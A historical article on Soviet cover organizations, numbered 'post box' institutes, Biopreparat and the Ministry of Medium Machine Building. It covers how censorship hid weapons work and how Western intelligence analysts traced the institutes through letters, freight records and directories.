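# Civilian cover organizations and numbered "post box" institutes in Soviet weapons programs

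## What were Soviet cover organizations, and whom were they meant to deceive?

A cover organization is a body whose public name and stated purpose hide part or all of its real work. For decades the Soviet Union used such bodies to conceal the design and production of weapons. Some research institutes were publicly known only by a mailbox number. The ministry that made nuclear warheads was called the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. From the mid-1970s, much of the biological weapons program ran through Biopreparat, an association that officials presented as a civilian pharmaceutical agency. All of these covers depended on the state's ownership of nearly all industry and its censorship of nearly all print.

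### The Soviet weapons bureaucracy

The Politburo, the small committee that led the Communist Party, made the final decisions on weapons. A Defense Council, usually chaired by the party's General Secretary, advised it. Using interviews with former Soviet planners, Zilinskas (2016) argues in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the party from 1964 to 1982, the Politburo left most military questions to the Ministry of Defense and its General Staff.

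Below the Politburo, the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK in Russian) coordinated military research, testing and production across the government. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the commission's members came from the defense industry ministries, the Ministry of Defense and the state planning agency. The commission apparently also helped supervise major projects at institutes of the Academy of Sciences, the country's leading body for basic research.

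Nine defense industrial ministries built the weapons. The CIA's *The Soviet Weapons Industry* (1986) reported that they oversaw at least 450 military research and development organizations and thousands of plants, about 150 of which assembled finished weapons. The Ministry of Defense, as the customer, set the requirements and kept tens of thousands of representatives at weapons facilities to check the work.

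Biological weapons did not fit this scheme. None of the nine ministries worked in modern biotechnology, so the program drew on other parts of the state. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), his testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, the historian Milton Leitenberg put the number of facilities at 40 to 50, plus a large test site. They belonged to the Ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health and to the "nominally civilian" Biopreparat. The Ministry of Defense's 15th Directorate ran the program. Civilian scientists also helped start it. Zilinskas assigns much of the responsibility to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an Academy biochemist who advised both the Politburo and the VPK in the early 1970s and pressed them to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

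Military and civilian production often shared a ministry and sometimes a site, so an outsider who saw tractors leave a factory could not conclude that the factory was civilian. The missile center at Dnepropetrovsk, the largest in the world, was also an important source of tractors. The CIA listed baby carriages and vacuum cleaners among the aviation ministry's consumer goods, and refrigerators among the munitions ministry's. Brezhnev said in 1971 that 42 percent of the defense industries' output went to civilian use, though some Western analysts thought he meant only one ministry.

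### Censorship and the missing name

In most industrial countries, a large unnamed factory would soon get a name from newspapers, telephone directories, company registers or maps. Soviet officials controlled all of these. *Secret Leviathan*, by the economic historian Mark Harrison, describes four supports of Soviet secrecy: state ownership of nearly everything, comprehensive censorship, the ruling party's conspiratorial habits, and a secret police that oversaw a secrecy office in every workplace. State ownership helped covers work because it left no competitor or independent publisher with a separate record of what a plant did.

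The censorship office, Glavlit, was founded in 1922, and by about 1930 its staff checked almost everything before it was printed or broadcast. Harrison measured how well this worked by searching some 600,000 Russian books for the word "Glavlit". Mentions rose through the 1920s, peaking at roughly one for every four books of average length, then fell almost to nothing in 1931. Apart from a few brief rises, they stayed there until the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed the controls. Since Glavlit could keep its own name out of print for half a century, it could also keep out the name of a weapons institute.

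The official list of state secrets grew from 12 sections in 1926 to 146 in 1980, according to Evgenia Lezina's *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy*. The list itself was secret from 1959. From 1963 the government put false coordinates and misplaced features on maps sold to the public, and in 1988 the country's chief cartographer acknowledged that his service had falsified virtually all its public maps.

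Lezina also found the secrecy offices, called First Departments from 1965, in bread factories, dairies and sewing works. This must have made weapons sites harder to pick out, because a guarded archive and a ban on talking to foreigners were ordinary in the Soviet Union. They would have attracted notice in a country where few institutions had anything to hide.

### Three ways to disguise an organization

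Soviet officials used three main methods, sometimes in combination:

- An anonymous number in place of a name. In 1918 the new government renamed the Duks aircraft works State Aviation Factory no. 1, and secret institutes later went by a mailbox number, or "post box" (*pochtovyi yashchik*).
- A dull name that sounds true. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, or Sredmash for short, ran the nuclear industry.
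- A civilian front that does real civilian work. Biopreparat was the largest case.

An outsider could learn almost nothing about an institute from its post box number, except that its name was being kept secret. Sredmash, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, avoided this problem because other ministries had similar names. The CIA's 1986 list of ministries also includes the Ministry of General Machine Building, which made ballistic missiles, the Ministry of Machine Building, which made munitions, and the Ministry of Heavy and Transport Machine Building, which made armored vehicles and diesel engines.

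A civilian front also has a legend, a prepared false account of what the establishment does. If the establishment really makes medicines, a visitor can confirm that part of the legend. But somebody then has to run the civilian business and let at least a few outsiders see it.

### What a cover hides, and from whom

A cover can hide an organization's existence, location, purpose, or size, and it may hide some of these but not others. Soviet censors concealed the existence of some closed cities, which were towns with controlled entry built around secret work. In other cases, the site was known but its purpose was secret. After the Second World War, the Ministry of Defense took over an infantry school in Sverdlovsk and opened an institute there with the stated purpose of research on military hygiene. According to Zilinskas, its main purpose was to mass-produce pathogens for weapons.

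Scale is perhaps the easiest thing to hide, since it can stay secret after everything else is known. Harrison quotes a colleague's discovery that the central government and its main economic committee issued 32,415 decrees between 1930 and 1941 and published only 3,990 of them. Historians had assumed that most had been published. Soviet officials also sometimes wanted to look stronger than they were. Zilinskas writes that in the 1970s they worked to make American planners overrate Soviet forces, and that senior U.S. officials came to believe, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was superior in chemical weapons.

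The deception was aimed at foreign governments and also at ordinary Soviet citizens, who were given false maps and censored newspapers. Government departments kept secrets from each other too. In 1948 the Interior Ministry refused to tell the Finance Ministry how many prisoners and guards were in its labor camps, although the Finance Ministry was drawing up the budget to feed them.

The cover was also meant to deceive the organization's own staff. Soviet security officers practiced compartmentation, giving each worker only the part of a secret that the job required. The biological program had its own special clearance, and Zilinskas thinks that probably only a few people even in the General Staff knew of it around 1970. Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to learn about decisions at the top. Scientists who knew they were making weapons could still be misled about the reason. All those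 interviewed by Zilinskas and Leitenberg had attended briefings at which the KGB, the secret police, told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American offensive program in 1969, and senior intelligence officials in Moscow would have known it.

Historians disagree about which audience mattered most. Harrison treats secrecy as part of the Soviet state from its first days and points to things its leaders hid chiefly from their own people, including the famines of 1933 and 1947. The Russian economist Dmitry Fomin (2026), in *Советская история секретности в контексте войн* ("The Soviet history of secrecy in the context of wars"), replies that the real reason was the enemy abroad. He notes that Soviet statistics were fairly open until the early 1930s and that the state began restricting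 them in 1932, after Japan occupied Manchuria. He also describes a very damaging leak. German intelligence recruited captured Soviet engineers to help draw up plans of Soviet factories, and in 1943 German bombers wrecked the wheel and chassis shops of the Gorky automobile plant, the only ones of their kind in the country.

Fomin's argument is persuasive for a wheel factory, but it explains less about why a government would hide a famine, and it only partly fits biological weapons. The biological weapons program expanded in the early 1970s, while relations with Washington were improving, although some Soviet planners may have sincerely believed that the Americans had kept a program too. The Soviets also had a reason to hide the work that had little to do with bombers, because it was about to become illegal.

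### Four dates of exposure

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. States signed it on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. According to a University of Maryland presentation (2013), it was the only treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons of mass destruction until the Chemical Weapons Convention some 20 years later. The Soviet Union signed the BWC just as it was beginning a massive expansion of its offensive program. Zilinskas attributes the program's classification, which was stricter than that of nuclear weapons, to this breach.

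How long did the deception last? The answer depends on what counts as its end, and there are four reasonable candidates:

- First suspicion, when outsiders first have grounds to think that an organization is not what it seems.
- Firm identification, when a foreign government concludes, on evidence it trusts, what the organization really does.
- Public exposure, when the real purpose becomes known to general readers, with enough support that a denial no longer settles the matter.
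- Official admission, when the responsible government acknowledges it.

How long the biological program as a whole stayed secret after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed in 1972 depends on what counts as exposure. In October 1979 a newspaper run by Soviet émigrés in West Germany reported that an explosion at a military factory in Sverdlovsk had released deadly bacteria and killed as many as a thousand people. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* recounts how Moscow conceded an outbreak with dozens of deaths and rejected the rest. The émigré report was vague, but anthrax spores had escaped from the "hygiene" institute. If that report counts, the secret lasted seven years at most. It lasted 17 years if the test is the first inside account given to a foreign government, which came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute,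 who defected to Britain in 1989. It lasted 20 years if the test is public admission by Moscow, which President Boris Yeltsin made in 1992. Under Vladimir Putin, senior Russian officials went back to saying that the work had been purely defensive.

The dates of suspicion, identification, and admission differ because each depends on different people. An accident or an odd purchase may be enough to make an analyst suspicious. Identification usually takes a better source, and a government that has one may keep quiet to protect it. The government that hid the program decides when to admit it.

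Exposing one facility did not necessarily expose others. The Sverdlovsk institute belonged to the Ministry of Defense, so an analyst who correctly identified it as a weapons plant in 1979 still had no reason to look at Biopreparat. Information available abroad could also remain secret within the Soviet Union, where Glavlit still censored what people read. The CIA's 1986 overview, which any American could order through the Library of Congress, lists Sredmash under "Nuclear weapons and high-energy lasers" and names its minister.

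### The state of the evidence

Historians know about these organizations from people who worked in them, archives, and declassified Western intelligence. The available sources vary by program, and those for biological weapons are poor. Zilinskas reports that all Soviet documents of the time on the offensive program remain classified in Russia, and that none of the officers and officials who ran it has spoken or written about it except to deny its existence or purpose. The remaining evidence comes from the civilian side. Some Biopreparat scientists defected, while others stayed in Russia and later published memoirs or gave interviews. Their accounts are the main basis of the standard history, by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, which FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls encyclopedic.

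These witnesses are more reliable about what happened in their own laboratories than about the reasons for it. They had picked up much of what they knew about military plans from casual conversations with officers. Pasechnik, for example, described the memorandum in which Ovchinnikov is supposed to have proposed the new program, but he had never read it and was repeating what friends in the Academy had told him. American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners between 1990 and 1993, but according to Zilinskas, the word "biological" does not occur in the two volumes of results.

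The files on the weapons are closed, but a few internal papers that came out by other routes give direct evidence of the concealment. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) presents documents, first disclosed by the journalist David Hoffman, in which the Soviet leadership debated the cover-up in the face of American and British protests.

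Numbered factories and the secrecy system itself are far better documented, because many archives opened after 1991. Dexter and Rodionov's *The Factories, Research and Design Establishments of the Soviet Defence Industry* (2026) lists 34,116 entries, up from 2,277 in the 2000 edition. The record still has gaps. Dexter and Rodionov believe that 90 percent of the numbered plants without a known location are already in the list under a later name, but they have not been able to match them. Lezina found many of the KGB's secrecy rules in Ukrainian and Lithuanian archives but could not obtain the 1966 list of state secrets. Fomin searched for Glavlit's lists of banned topics and found only one, from 1976, which had survived because a literary magazine had a copy.

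Dated Western intelligence papers help establish what a foreign government believed and when, though an agency may know more than it publishes. They are a poor guide to what went on inside an institute. In the CIA's 1986 list of 17 ministries and their military products, the only biological item is a detector for biological and chemical attack, attributed to the Ministry of the Electrical Equipment Industry.

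## How did a post box number hide an institute, and how did foreigners decode it?

A post box number hid what an institute worked on much better than it hid the institute itself. Neighbors knew that a "post box" was a defense employer, and foreign analysts could often learn more from the letters, freight and people going in and out. The numbers began as an administrative convenience after the revolution, and Soviet officials turned them into a cover over about fifty years.

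### From factory numbers to mailbox addresses

During the civil war the new government nationalized the aircraft works and numbered them. Cooper, Dexter and Harrison (1999), in *The numbered factories and other establishments of the Soviet defence industry, 1927–67*, suggest that convenience mattered as much as security at this stage, because people still called factories by their former owners' names. The early scheme was confusing because GAZ stood for both "state aircraft factory" and "state automobile factory", so Moscow had two plants called GAZ no. 1.

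Security became a priority in the late 1920s. In 1927, amid heightened concern about defense, officials numbered the core defense plants 1 to 56. Some of the new numbers were easy to link to the old ones. Aircraft factory no. 3, for example, became no. 23, and no. 4 became no. 24. Officials took most of another decade to settle on a single national list, and a decree of July 1934 still referred to two factories no. 19, one for aircraft engines and one in the shipbuilding industry. In the late 1930s officials extended the numbers to civilian plants that had taken on military orders. Newspapers could print a factory's number but not its name or location. A few plants were too well known for this to help, and the Kirov works in Leningrad seems to have had no number before the war.

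During the evacuation of 1941, many plants moved east ahead of the German army and kept their numbers. If military work later resumed at the old site, that site got a new number. Factory no. 1, the former Duks aircraft works, moved from Moscow to Kuibyshev (now Samara) and was still no. 1 after the war. Anyone abroad with a list from the 1930s would have had the wrong number for many plants in Moscow and Leningrad. A plant could also keep its number when its product changed. Factory no. 1 switched from aircraft to missiles in 1958, according to the list that accompanies the 1999 guide, *Factories and shipyards*.

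From about the end of the 1940s, officials stopped publishing factory numbers and gave each defense establishment a second number, for a mailbox. The mailbox was called a post box (p/ya) or sometimes a subscription box (a/ya). Cooper and colleagues could find no clear logic in which establishments got which type. The secret police almost certainly ran the system.

The change came soon after a decree of June 1947 on the disclosure of state secrets. Harrison (2010), in *Secrecy and Transaction Costs*, explains that the decree targeted people who gave secrets away unintentionally, because the law already punished spies and traitors severely. Its pretext was the case of a married couple, both Soviet biologists, who with some official encouragement had shared early results on anti-cancer agents with American specialists. Some mailbox covers were older than the decree, though. By late 1946, German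 scientists in the Soviet atomic program were writing home from a box number in Moscow.

The system changed again after 1965, when the government re-established the defense industry ministries. Probably in 1967, the KGB introduced box numbers made up of one letter and four digits, such as Biopreparat's A-1063. These new numbers were classified. In the same period, many institutes received open names or went back to their traditional ones. Cooper and colleagues do not explain why, but an institute with a classified number presumably needed a name it could print on ordinary letters. In 1989 the government decided to replace the box numbers with real names, with a transition period ending on 1 January 1991. The nuclear industry kept some of the old numbers for several more years.

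### Several names for one institute

For much of the postwar period, defense establishments had a secret designation for classified papers and a box number for mail. Many also had an open name, especially after 1965. The secret designation usually combined a number with an abbreviation, such as NII for a research institute and KB or OKB for a design bureau. The examples below come from Cooper and colleagues.

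| Establishment | Secret designation | Box number | Open name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile factory, Dnepropetrovsk | Factory no. 586 | p/ya 186 | Southern Machine-Building Factory |
| Lead institute for solid-fuel missiles, Moscow | NII-1 | p/ya 2227 | Thermal Technology Institute |
| Space industry institute, Moscow | NII-627 | a/ya 496 | All-Union Electromechanics Scientific Research Institute |
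| Nuclear industry institute, Moscow | NII-9 | a/ya 369 | Scientific Research Institute for Inorganic Materials |
| Microelectronics design bureau, Leningrad | KB-2 | a/ya 155, later p/ya G-4783 | Leningrad Design Bureau |

The open names were also covers, like the dull ministry names. "Thermal technology" fairly describes rocket engines, but few readers would have guessed missiles from it, and "Leningrad Design Bureau" did not reveal what the bureau designed. Inside the state, officials used the open name and the number together. *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) cites a KGB report of July 1987 whose heading gives both the Scientific Research Institute of Electrography and its number, p/ya G-4602.

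It is hard to say how many establishments had such numbers. The guide by Dexter and Rodionov has 34,116 entries, but not all are post boxes. They include civilian plants that could have switched to military work, plants that did military work only during the Second World War, and some that may only have been planned. An establishment that changed its name or city can appear twice. The 1999 list covered only factories and shipyards, and its compilers traced 607 different factory numbers between 1 and 1127.

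### Marfino and Research Institute No. 88

The secret-telephone laboratory at Marfino, in what is now northern Moscow, had five names in eight years. According to Concern Avtomatika's own *History*, a special prison, No. 16, opened there in 1947. The next year the Council of Ministers set up Laboratory No. 8 there to develop equipment for secret high-frequency communications. The laboratory became State Research Institute No. 2 in 1952 and then the enterprise PO Box 37. In 1955 it took the open name Scientific Research Institute of Automation, and after several reorganizations it became Concern Avtomatika in 2010.

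Nobody could have worked out from the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 37 that they all belonged to one establishment. The open name, Institute of Automation, was not much more help, because "automation" does not suggest ciphers. In 1960 the institute produced what the company calls the first generation of Soviet cryptographic equipment. Marfino got its open name about ten years before such names became common, so practice evidently varied between institutes. The company lists PO Box 37 and the Institute of Automation as successive names, but they may have overlapped, since elsewhere a box number was usually used alongside another name.

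Research Institute No. 88 (NII-88), a center of missile development, stood in Kaliningrad, a town just northeast of Moscow, not the Baltic port of the same name. According to the CIA's *Moscow Guided Missile Plant and Experimental Station Kaliningrad No 88, USSR* (1965), the complex had three adjoining areas, each with its own guarded perimeter and box number. The missile factory was Post Box 924, the rocket design bureau was Post Box 651, and the institute was Post Box 989, so their mailing addresses did not show that they were neighbors.

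### What the neighbors knew

The term was no secret inside the country. In *Some pages from the book 39 Years at Top Secret Re*, the engineer Alla Valko recalls that until the early 1990s "postal boxes" was the general term for organizations in the defense sector, which operated in both major cities and small towns. Her claim that practically the entire adult population worked for them is an exaggeration, but it suggests how ordinary such a job was. When she mentioned her old work to a young woman a few years before 2018, the woman had no idea what she meant.

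A box number marked its sender as a secret employer, but there were so many post boxes that a spy learned little from this. A bureau that designed gyroscopes and a factory that made nerve gas would have had the same kind of address.

Another weakness was that the number stayed the same for years, so it worked as a name even though it had no meaning. Each time it appeared on a letter or a freight bill, an analyst could add to the file on it and eventually work out what it was meant to hide. The new format of 1967 must have made many such files harder to use, whether or not the KGB intended this.

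### How foreign analysts traced the boxes

In 1954–55, Sinkov, then an official of the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, surveyed the available sources on secret Soviet research in *Soviet Science and Technology*. He rated captured equipment from the Korean War as the most fruitful recent source on Soviet technology. Engineers who took it apart could sometimes learn where the factory was. Scientific journals were reliable but incomplete, since Soviet officials screened everything in them. American analysts received about 240 volumes of Soviet periodicals in 1953, up from 180 in 1950. Defectors were of limited help because most had held junior jobs and, due to compartmentation, knew in detail only the component they had worked on.

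The best-documented case of decoding is Post Box 1037P, Moscow. Henry Lowenhaupt described it for his CIA colleagues in 1967 in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, which the agency released in the 1990s. After World War II, the Soviet Union recruited well over a hundred German technicians for atomic work, in groups under a few leading scientists. American and British intelligence officers intercepted their letters home. After four German scientists who had been to the Soviet Union for job interviews defected to the West in early 1947, Soviet security officers censored every letter strictly, and every letter had the same return address, 1037P. The writers were working at sites near Moscow, in the Urals and on the Black Sea coast.

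The analysts first sorted the letter writers into groups. Several letters mentioned the death of a small child who had been playing with matches, so their writers probably lived in the same place. Other letters mentioned the same outbreak of scarlet fever, or visits between the same two families. From hundreds of such details the analysts identified seven groups, but they still had to find out where each one was.

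British analysts used descriptions of the weather in censored letters to find the biophysicists under Hans Born. The censors had cut so much else that the letters described the weather at length. For each day described, the analysts checked weather charts of the whole Soviet Union and marked the hilly regions that matched. After they had checked about a dozen days, only one stretch of the Urals, around the city of Sverdlovsk, had matched every time.

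One member of the group had also described his journey there. He spent 10 December in a city with an underground railway, which at the time could only be Moscow, and reached the next large town on 12 December. The following evening he traveled five more hours by train, then two hours by bus. The analysts checked railway timetables and found only one train that fit, from Sverdlovsk south to Kyshtym. In 1951 they placed the group within about 20 miles of Kyshtym. A reactor near the town had made the plutonium for the first Soviet atomic bomb, so this was a sensible place to study the effects of radiation.

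They found the reactor specialists under Heinz Pose in much the same way. The letters mentioned a train journey of two and a half hours to Moscow, good swimming in a river, new suburbs under construction and a hospital 15 kilometers away. About ten other places were the right distance from Moscow by train, but only Obnino station, southwest of the city, fitted the other clues. In August 1953 a Western military attaché photographed the area from the railway, and the picture showed a chimney of the kind reactors usually required. Photo interpreters compared it with German aerial photographs from the war and worked out that the chimney was almost 210 feet high. The next year the Soviet government announced that the world's first nuclear power station had started up at Obninsk, the town that Obnino station served.

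Other clues came from public sources. A defector had confused the numbers of two secret laboratories in Moscow, so CIA staff took the 1951 Moscow telephone directory, which listed each subscriber separately, and rearranged it by street address and telephone number. A 1944 newspaper clipping gave an address for "Laboratory No. 2 of the Academy of Sciences", and at that address they found three telephone numbers with several hundred people listed under them. One was Igor Kurchatov, a nuclear physicist who the CIA already knew had worked on uranium.

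By 1952 or 1953 most of the scientists had moved to Post Box 3122 in Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. The analysts had only the postmarks to confirm the location until Verena Weber wrote to her aunt about a solar eclipse. She gave the date, 30 June 1954, and said the eclipse reached 97 percent and lasted from half past four to half past six. The U.S. Naval Observatory confirmed that these details fitted Sukhumi.

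Freight records were a more direct way to decode a post box number. Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* describes how a chemical engineer in Berlin reported in December 1946 that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. The German uranium project had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into metal. American and British officers surveyed the other uses and found no normal industry that needed so much calcium of such high purity. By late 1947, a source with access to the firm's records had supplied a shipping document for three railway cars of calcium that had left the plant on 26 July, addressed to Post Box 3, Elektrostal, on the Kursk Railroad. Letters and earlier ore shipments had already pointed to Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow, and the document confirmed that a uranium factory was there.

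Lowenhaupt took part in this work and was telling colleagues about its successes, so his account should be read with some caution. But he could check many of the deductions later. From mid-1954 German prisoners of war who had worked with the scientists came home, and most of the scientists followed in April 1955. They confirmed that Born's group had been near Kyshtym and Pose's at Obninsk. Soviet officials had kept the scientists away from secret work for about three years before letting them go, but interrogators still obtained many technical details and names from those who defected.

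Lowenhaupt also reports failures. British intelligence heard that the calcium specialists were at "Sverdlov near Gorki", but their chief dismissed the report because no such town existed. Years later Lowenhaupt found that Sverdlov was the name of an explosives plant in that area. The returning prisoners had heard of a uranium enrichment plant, but only by the nickname "Kefirstadt", after the fermented milk people drank there. Although American analysts knew a good deal about Elektrostal by June 1947, they put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at January 1950, and the first test took place in August 1949.

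Foreigners also located NII-88 before they understood what it made. In the CIA's *Guided Missile Factory at Kaliningrad*, returned German prisoners described a missile factory and a gun factory on either side of a railway line, but disagreed about which was which. On 9 December 1948, intelligence officers of the US Air Force (1948) wrote that the Kaliningrad factory was probably making missiles for development and testing, and they thought the missile was a "V-4" with five rocket nozzles. The CIA's *Rocket and Aircraft Development at Branch No. 1, Institute 88, Gorodomlya Island* describes more modest work in the same year, a modification of the German V-2.

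By 1965 the CIA could measure individual buildings from photographs. One tower was 105 feet high, which matched an earlier report of a 32-meter tower for pressure tests with water. Even then, CIA analysts called the southern area only the "probable" location of the institute. Photographs could show a building's size and sometimes its function, but the institute's name and box number had to come from people or documents.

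Emigrants were another source, though a slow one. Henry Firdman worked at the Leningrad microelectronics bureau from 1959 to 1973 and published a study of it, including its box number, in the United States in 1984. Most Soviet institutes had no German scientists with relatives in the West, and few had a former employee who emigrated and published such a study. This limits the conclusions that can be drawn from Post Box 1037P, where analysts depended on foreigners inside the secret program who were allowed to write home.

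### When did the covers fail?

The dates of exposure varied across the system's thousands of organizations, and for most of them at least one of the four dates (first suspicion, firm identification, public exposure and official admission) is missing. Foreigners first suspected the Elektrostal plant in the autumn of 1946 and firmly identified it around late 1947. They suspected Obninsk from the early 1950s and firmly identified it in 1953 or 1954. Obninsk's public exposure and official admission both came in 1954, although the Soviet government admitted only to a power station, not to the other work there.

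Suspicion about NII-88 dates back to at least 1948. The CIA had identified the institute by March 1960, when it issued a report on "Scientific Research Institute and Experimental Factory 88", and probably some years earlier. By 1953 it was issuing papers on individual numbered institutes in Leningrad, including *Scientific Research Institute No. 380 (NII-380)* (1953) and *Site Layout of Institute 49, Leningrad* (1953). Firdman made the Leningrad microelectronics bureau public in 1984. The government probably did not officially acknowledge many establishments until it gave up box numbers between 1989 and 1991.

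Foreign governments therefore identified some post boxes within a year or two, while the public waited decades. The agencies that decoded them also kept the results secret.

### What the numbers cost

Secrecy took up a lot of labor. Siddiqi argues that a "parasitic bureaucracy" grew alongside the main censorship system, a second layer of offices and paperwork that existed only because of the secrecy rules. He says officials in workplace First Departments and in the special stores where libraries kept censored books concentrated on knowledge in physical form, as documents and the rooms that held them. In 1970, for example, the censorship office ordered checks on how organizations used their copying machines.

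The word "parasitic" may be unfair to a First Department at a missile plant, which had real secrets to protect. It seems to fit better for the First Departments that Lezina also found at dairies and bread factories.

Harrison's evidence of lost business comes from labor camps rather than weapons institutes. The camps' locations became one of the most closely guarded state secrets after the 1947 decree, and in January 1949 the Interior Ministry ordered camps to use mailbox numbers in all non-secret correspondence. The Volga camp, for example, became "Shcherbakov town, mailbox no. 229". Harrison reconstructs the consequences from a single archive file.

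Within weeks the camps were having trouble buying things. In Moldavia the oil supplier sent back fuel orders because they contained a camp's address, which made them secret, and the supplier could accept secret orders only from military units. Orders for meat and grain ran into the same problem. The State Bank held accounts under the camps' full names and refused payments because it could not match those names to mailbox numbers. The camps were no longer allowed to tell the bank the names it already had on file. The bank also charged a penalty of 100 rubles for each incorrect debit. The head of the Volga camp noticed that his letterhead gave the camp's name and the envelope gave its mailbox and town, so anyone who combined the two had a state secret.

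Interior Ministry officials spent more than a year considering solutions. One plan was to rename the camps as army units. The ministry's own accountants objected that army units could not hold the right kind of bank account and that the camps would lose 10.6 billion rubles in credits. A State Bank official added that the plan would not keep the secret, because everyone knew the bank did not finance real army units and a "unit" that needed large sums from it would attract attention. Eighteen months after the first complaints, the problem was still unresolved, and one timber camp had been waiting months for the new rubber stamps it had requested.

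Harrison is cautious about how much this proves. He cannot put a figure on the losses, and the camps kept operating because managers quietly broke the rules and wrote to their superiors to cover themselves. Nothing in the file explains why a labor camp's location had to be so secret. Many people probably knew where the camps were, but a bank clerk needed proof of a customer's identity and could not make a transfer based on local gossip.

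The episode may also exaggerate the difficulties for weapons institutes, which had used box numbers for longer and seem to have managed better. The State Bank official recommended that the camps copy the defense industry's mailbox system. That system could work only if someone at the bank and on the railway knew which customer was behind each number, and the secret could leak from any of those records. The calcium from Bitterfeld could reach Post Box 3 only because the freight papers also named the town and the railway line.

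## How was the nuclear weapons program hidden behind the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, and when was it recognized?

The uranium factory at Elektrostal, the reactor town of Obninsk and the German laboratories on the Black Sea all ended up under a single organization in Moscow. It was called the First Chief Directorate until 1953, and then the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, or Sredmash. Neither name indicated nuclear work. But by 1953 the American and British governments had known for years that the Soviet Union was making atomic weapons, and they knew who several of the people in charge were, so the new name hid little from them. Other details stayed secret much longer, including how much material the plants made and how one site made it.

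### Numbered directorates and code names for uranium

In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership created a Special Committee to build an atomic bomb, chaired by Lavrenty Beria, head of the secret police, then called the NKVD. The First Chief Directorate carried out the committee's plans under Boris Vannikov, who had managed munitions production during the war. The directorate's numbered name did not reveal its purpose, and foreign analysts had trouble establishing even when it began. The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954), the summary of a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies, dated it to November 1945. But *Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi, 2021), a history of the closed cities, cites an order of 4 September 1945 that had already transferred a planning institute to the directorate.

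The secret police also ran their own atomic laboratories and plants. According to *Avraamy Pavlovich*, a biographical account of Vannikov's deputy Avraamy Zavenyagin, several of them belonged to a Special Metallurgical Administration. The name was accurate in a sense, since uranium and plutonium are metals. The administration included a uranium mining combine at Leninabad in Central Asia and the Moscow institute NII-9, which worked on plutonium.

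Managers inside the program avoided the word "uranium". *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Bukharin's 2004 article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists many code names used for it in the late 1940s and early 1950s, including lead, tar, phosphorus, titanium and bismuth. Each plant had its own set of names and changed it from time to time. The huge Soviet company that mined uranium in East Germany was called Wismut, the German word for bismuth.

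Compartmentation was nearly complete. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the plutonium purification shop at the first production complex, recalled sending plutonium paste in a box to the next plant without knowing how much the box held. Even after he became the plant's chief engineer, only the director of the complex knew the production plan. Gladyshev thought the security rules "bordered on insanity" and sometimes endangered workers.

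Soviet diplomats meanwhile hinted that the program had succeeded. In November 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov said that the secret of the atomic bomb had long ceased to exist. The leadership wanted foreigners to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb, or at least not to rule it out, without learning who was making it or where.

### A ministry with a prewar name

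On 26 June 1953, Beria's colleagues in the leadership arrested him and created Sredmash. The new ministry took over the First Chief Directorate, with its mines, plants, laboratories and closed towns, and the Third Chief Directorate, which had been developing air defense missiles. Bukharin describes the change as partly a return to normal. Purges after Beria's fall removed many secret police officers from the nuclear complex, and the program came to resemble the other defense industry ministries.

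"Medium machine building" sounded ordinary because the name had belonged to the motor industry. From 1939 a People's Commissariat of Medium Machine Building, as ministries were then called, had run the motor vehicle plants. A report in CIA files reproduces a secret Soviet plan for steel production in 1941 that lists Medium Machine Building between Heavy and General Machine Building, with 650,000 of the country's 22.4 million tons. The first minister of Sredmash, Vyacheslav Malyshev, had headed the prewar commissariat in 1940 and 1941. A foreign reader who saw his new title in a Soviet newspaper could easily have thought that the government had revived the old department under its old chief.

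The name had a weakness: other ministries were now making the cars and tractors, so a careful reader might have wondered what the Ministry of Medium Machine Building made. The government still used the method again in 1965, when it gave the ministry that made strategic missiles the name General Machine Building, which was also familiar from before the war.

Sredmash kept its name for 36 years. In 1989 the government merged it with the ministry that ran civilian nuclear power stations to form the Ministry of Atomic Power and Industry.

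### Ten towns in the forest

Some of the program's laboratories were in Moscow and other open cities. The government built ten closed cities, most of them in the Urals and western Siberia, to make plutonium and enriched uranium and to design and assemble warheads. The table is based on Bukharin's work.

| Proper name | Numbered name | CIA's name | Founded | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov | Arzamas-16 | Sarova | 1946 | Warhead design and assembly |
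| Novouralsk | Sverdlovsk-44 | Verkh-Neivinsk | 1946 | Enriched uranium |
| Ozersk | Chelyabinsk-40, later Chelyabinsk-65 | Kyshtym | 1947 | Plutonium |
| Lesnoy | Sverdlovsk-45 | Nizhnaya Tura | 1947 | Enriched uranium, then warhead assembly |
| Seversk | Tomsk-7 | Tomsk | 1949 | Plutonium and enriched uranium |
| Zheleznogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-26 | Dodonovo | 1950 | Plutonium |
| Trekhgorny | Zlatoust-36 | Yuryuzan | 1952 | Warhead assembly |
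| Zarechny | Penza-19 | Penza | 1955 | Warhead assembly |
| Zelenogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-45 | Zaozerniy | 1956 | Enriched uranium |
| Snezhinsk | Chelyabinsk-70 | Kasli | 1957 | Warhead design |

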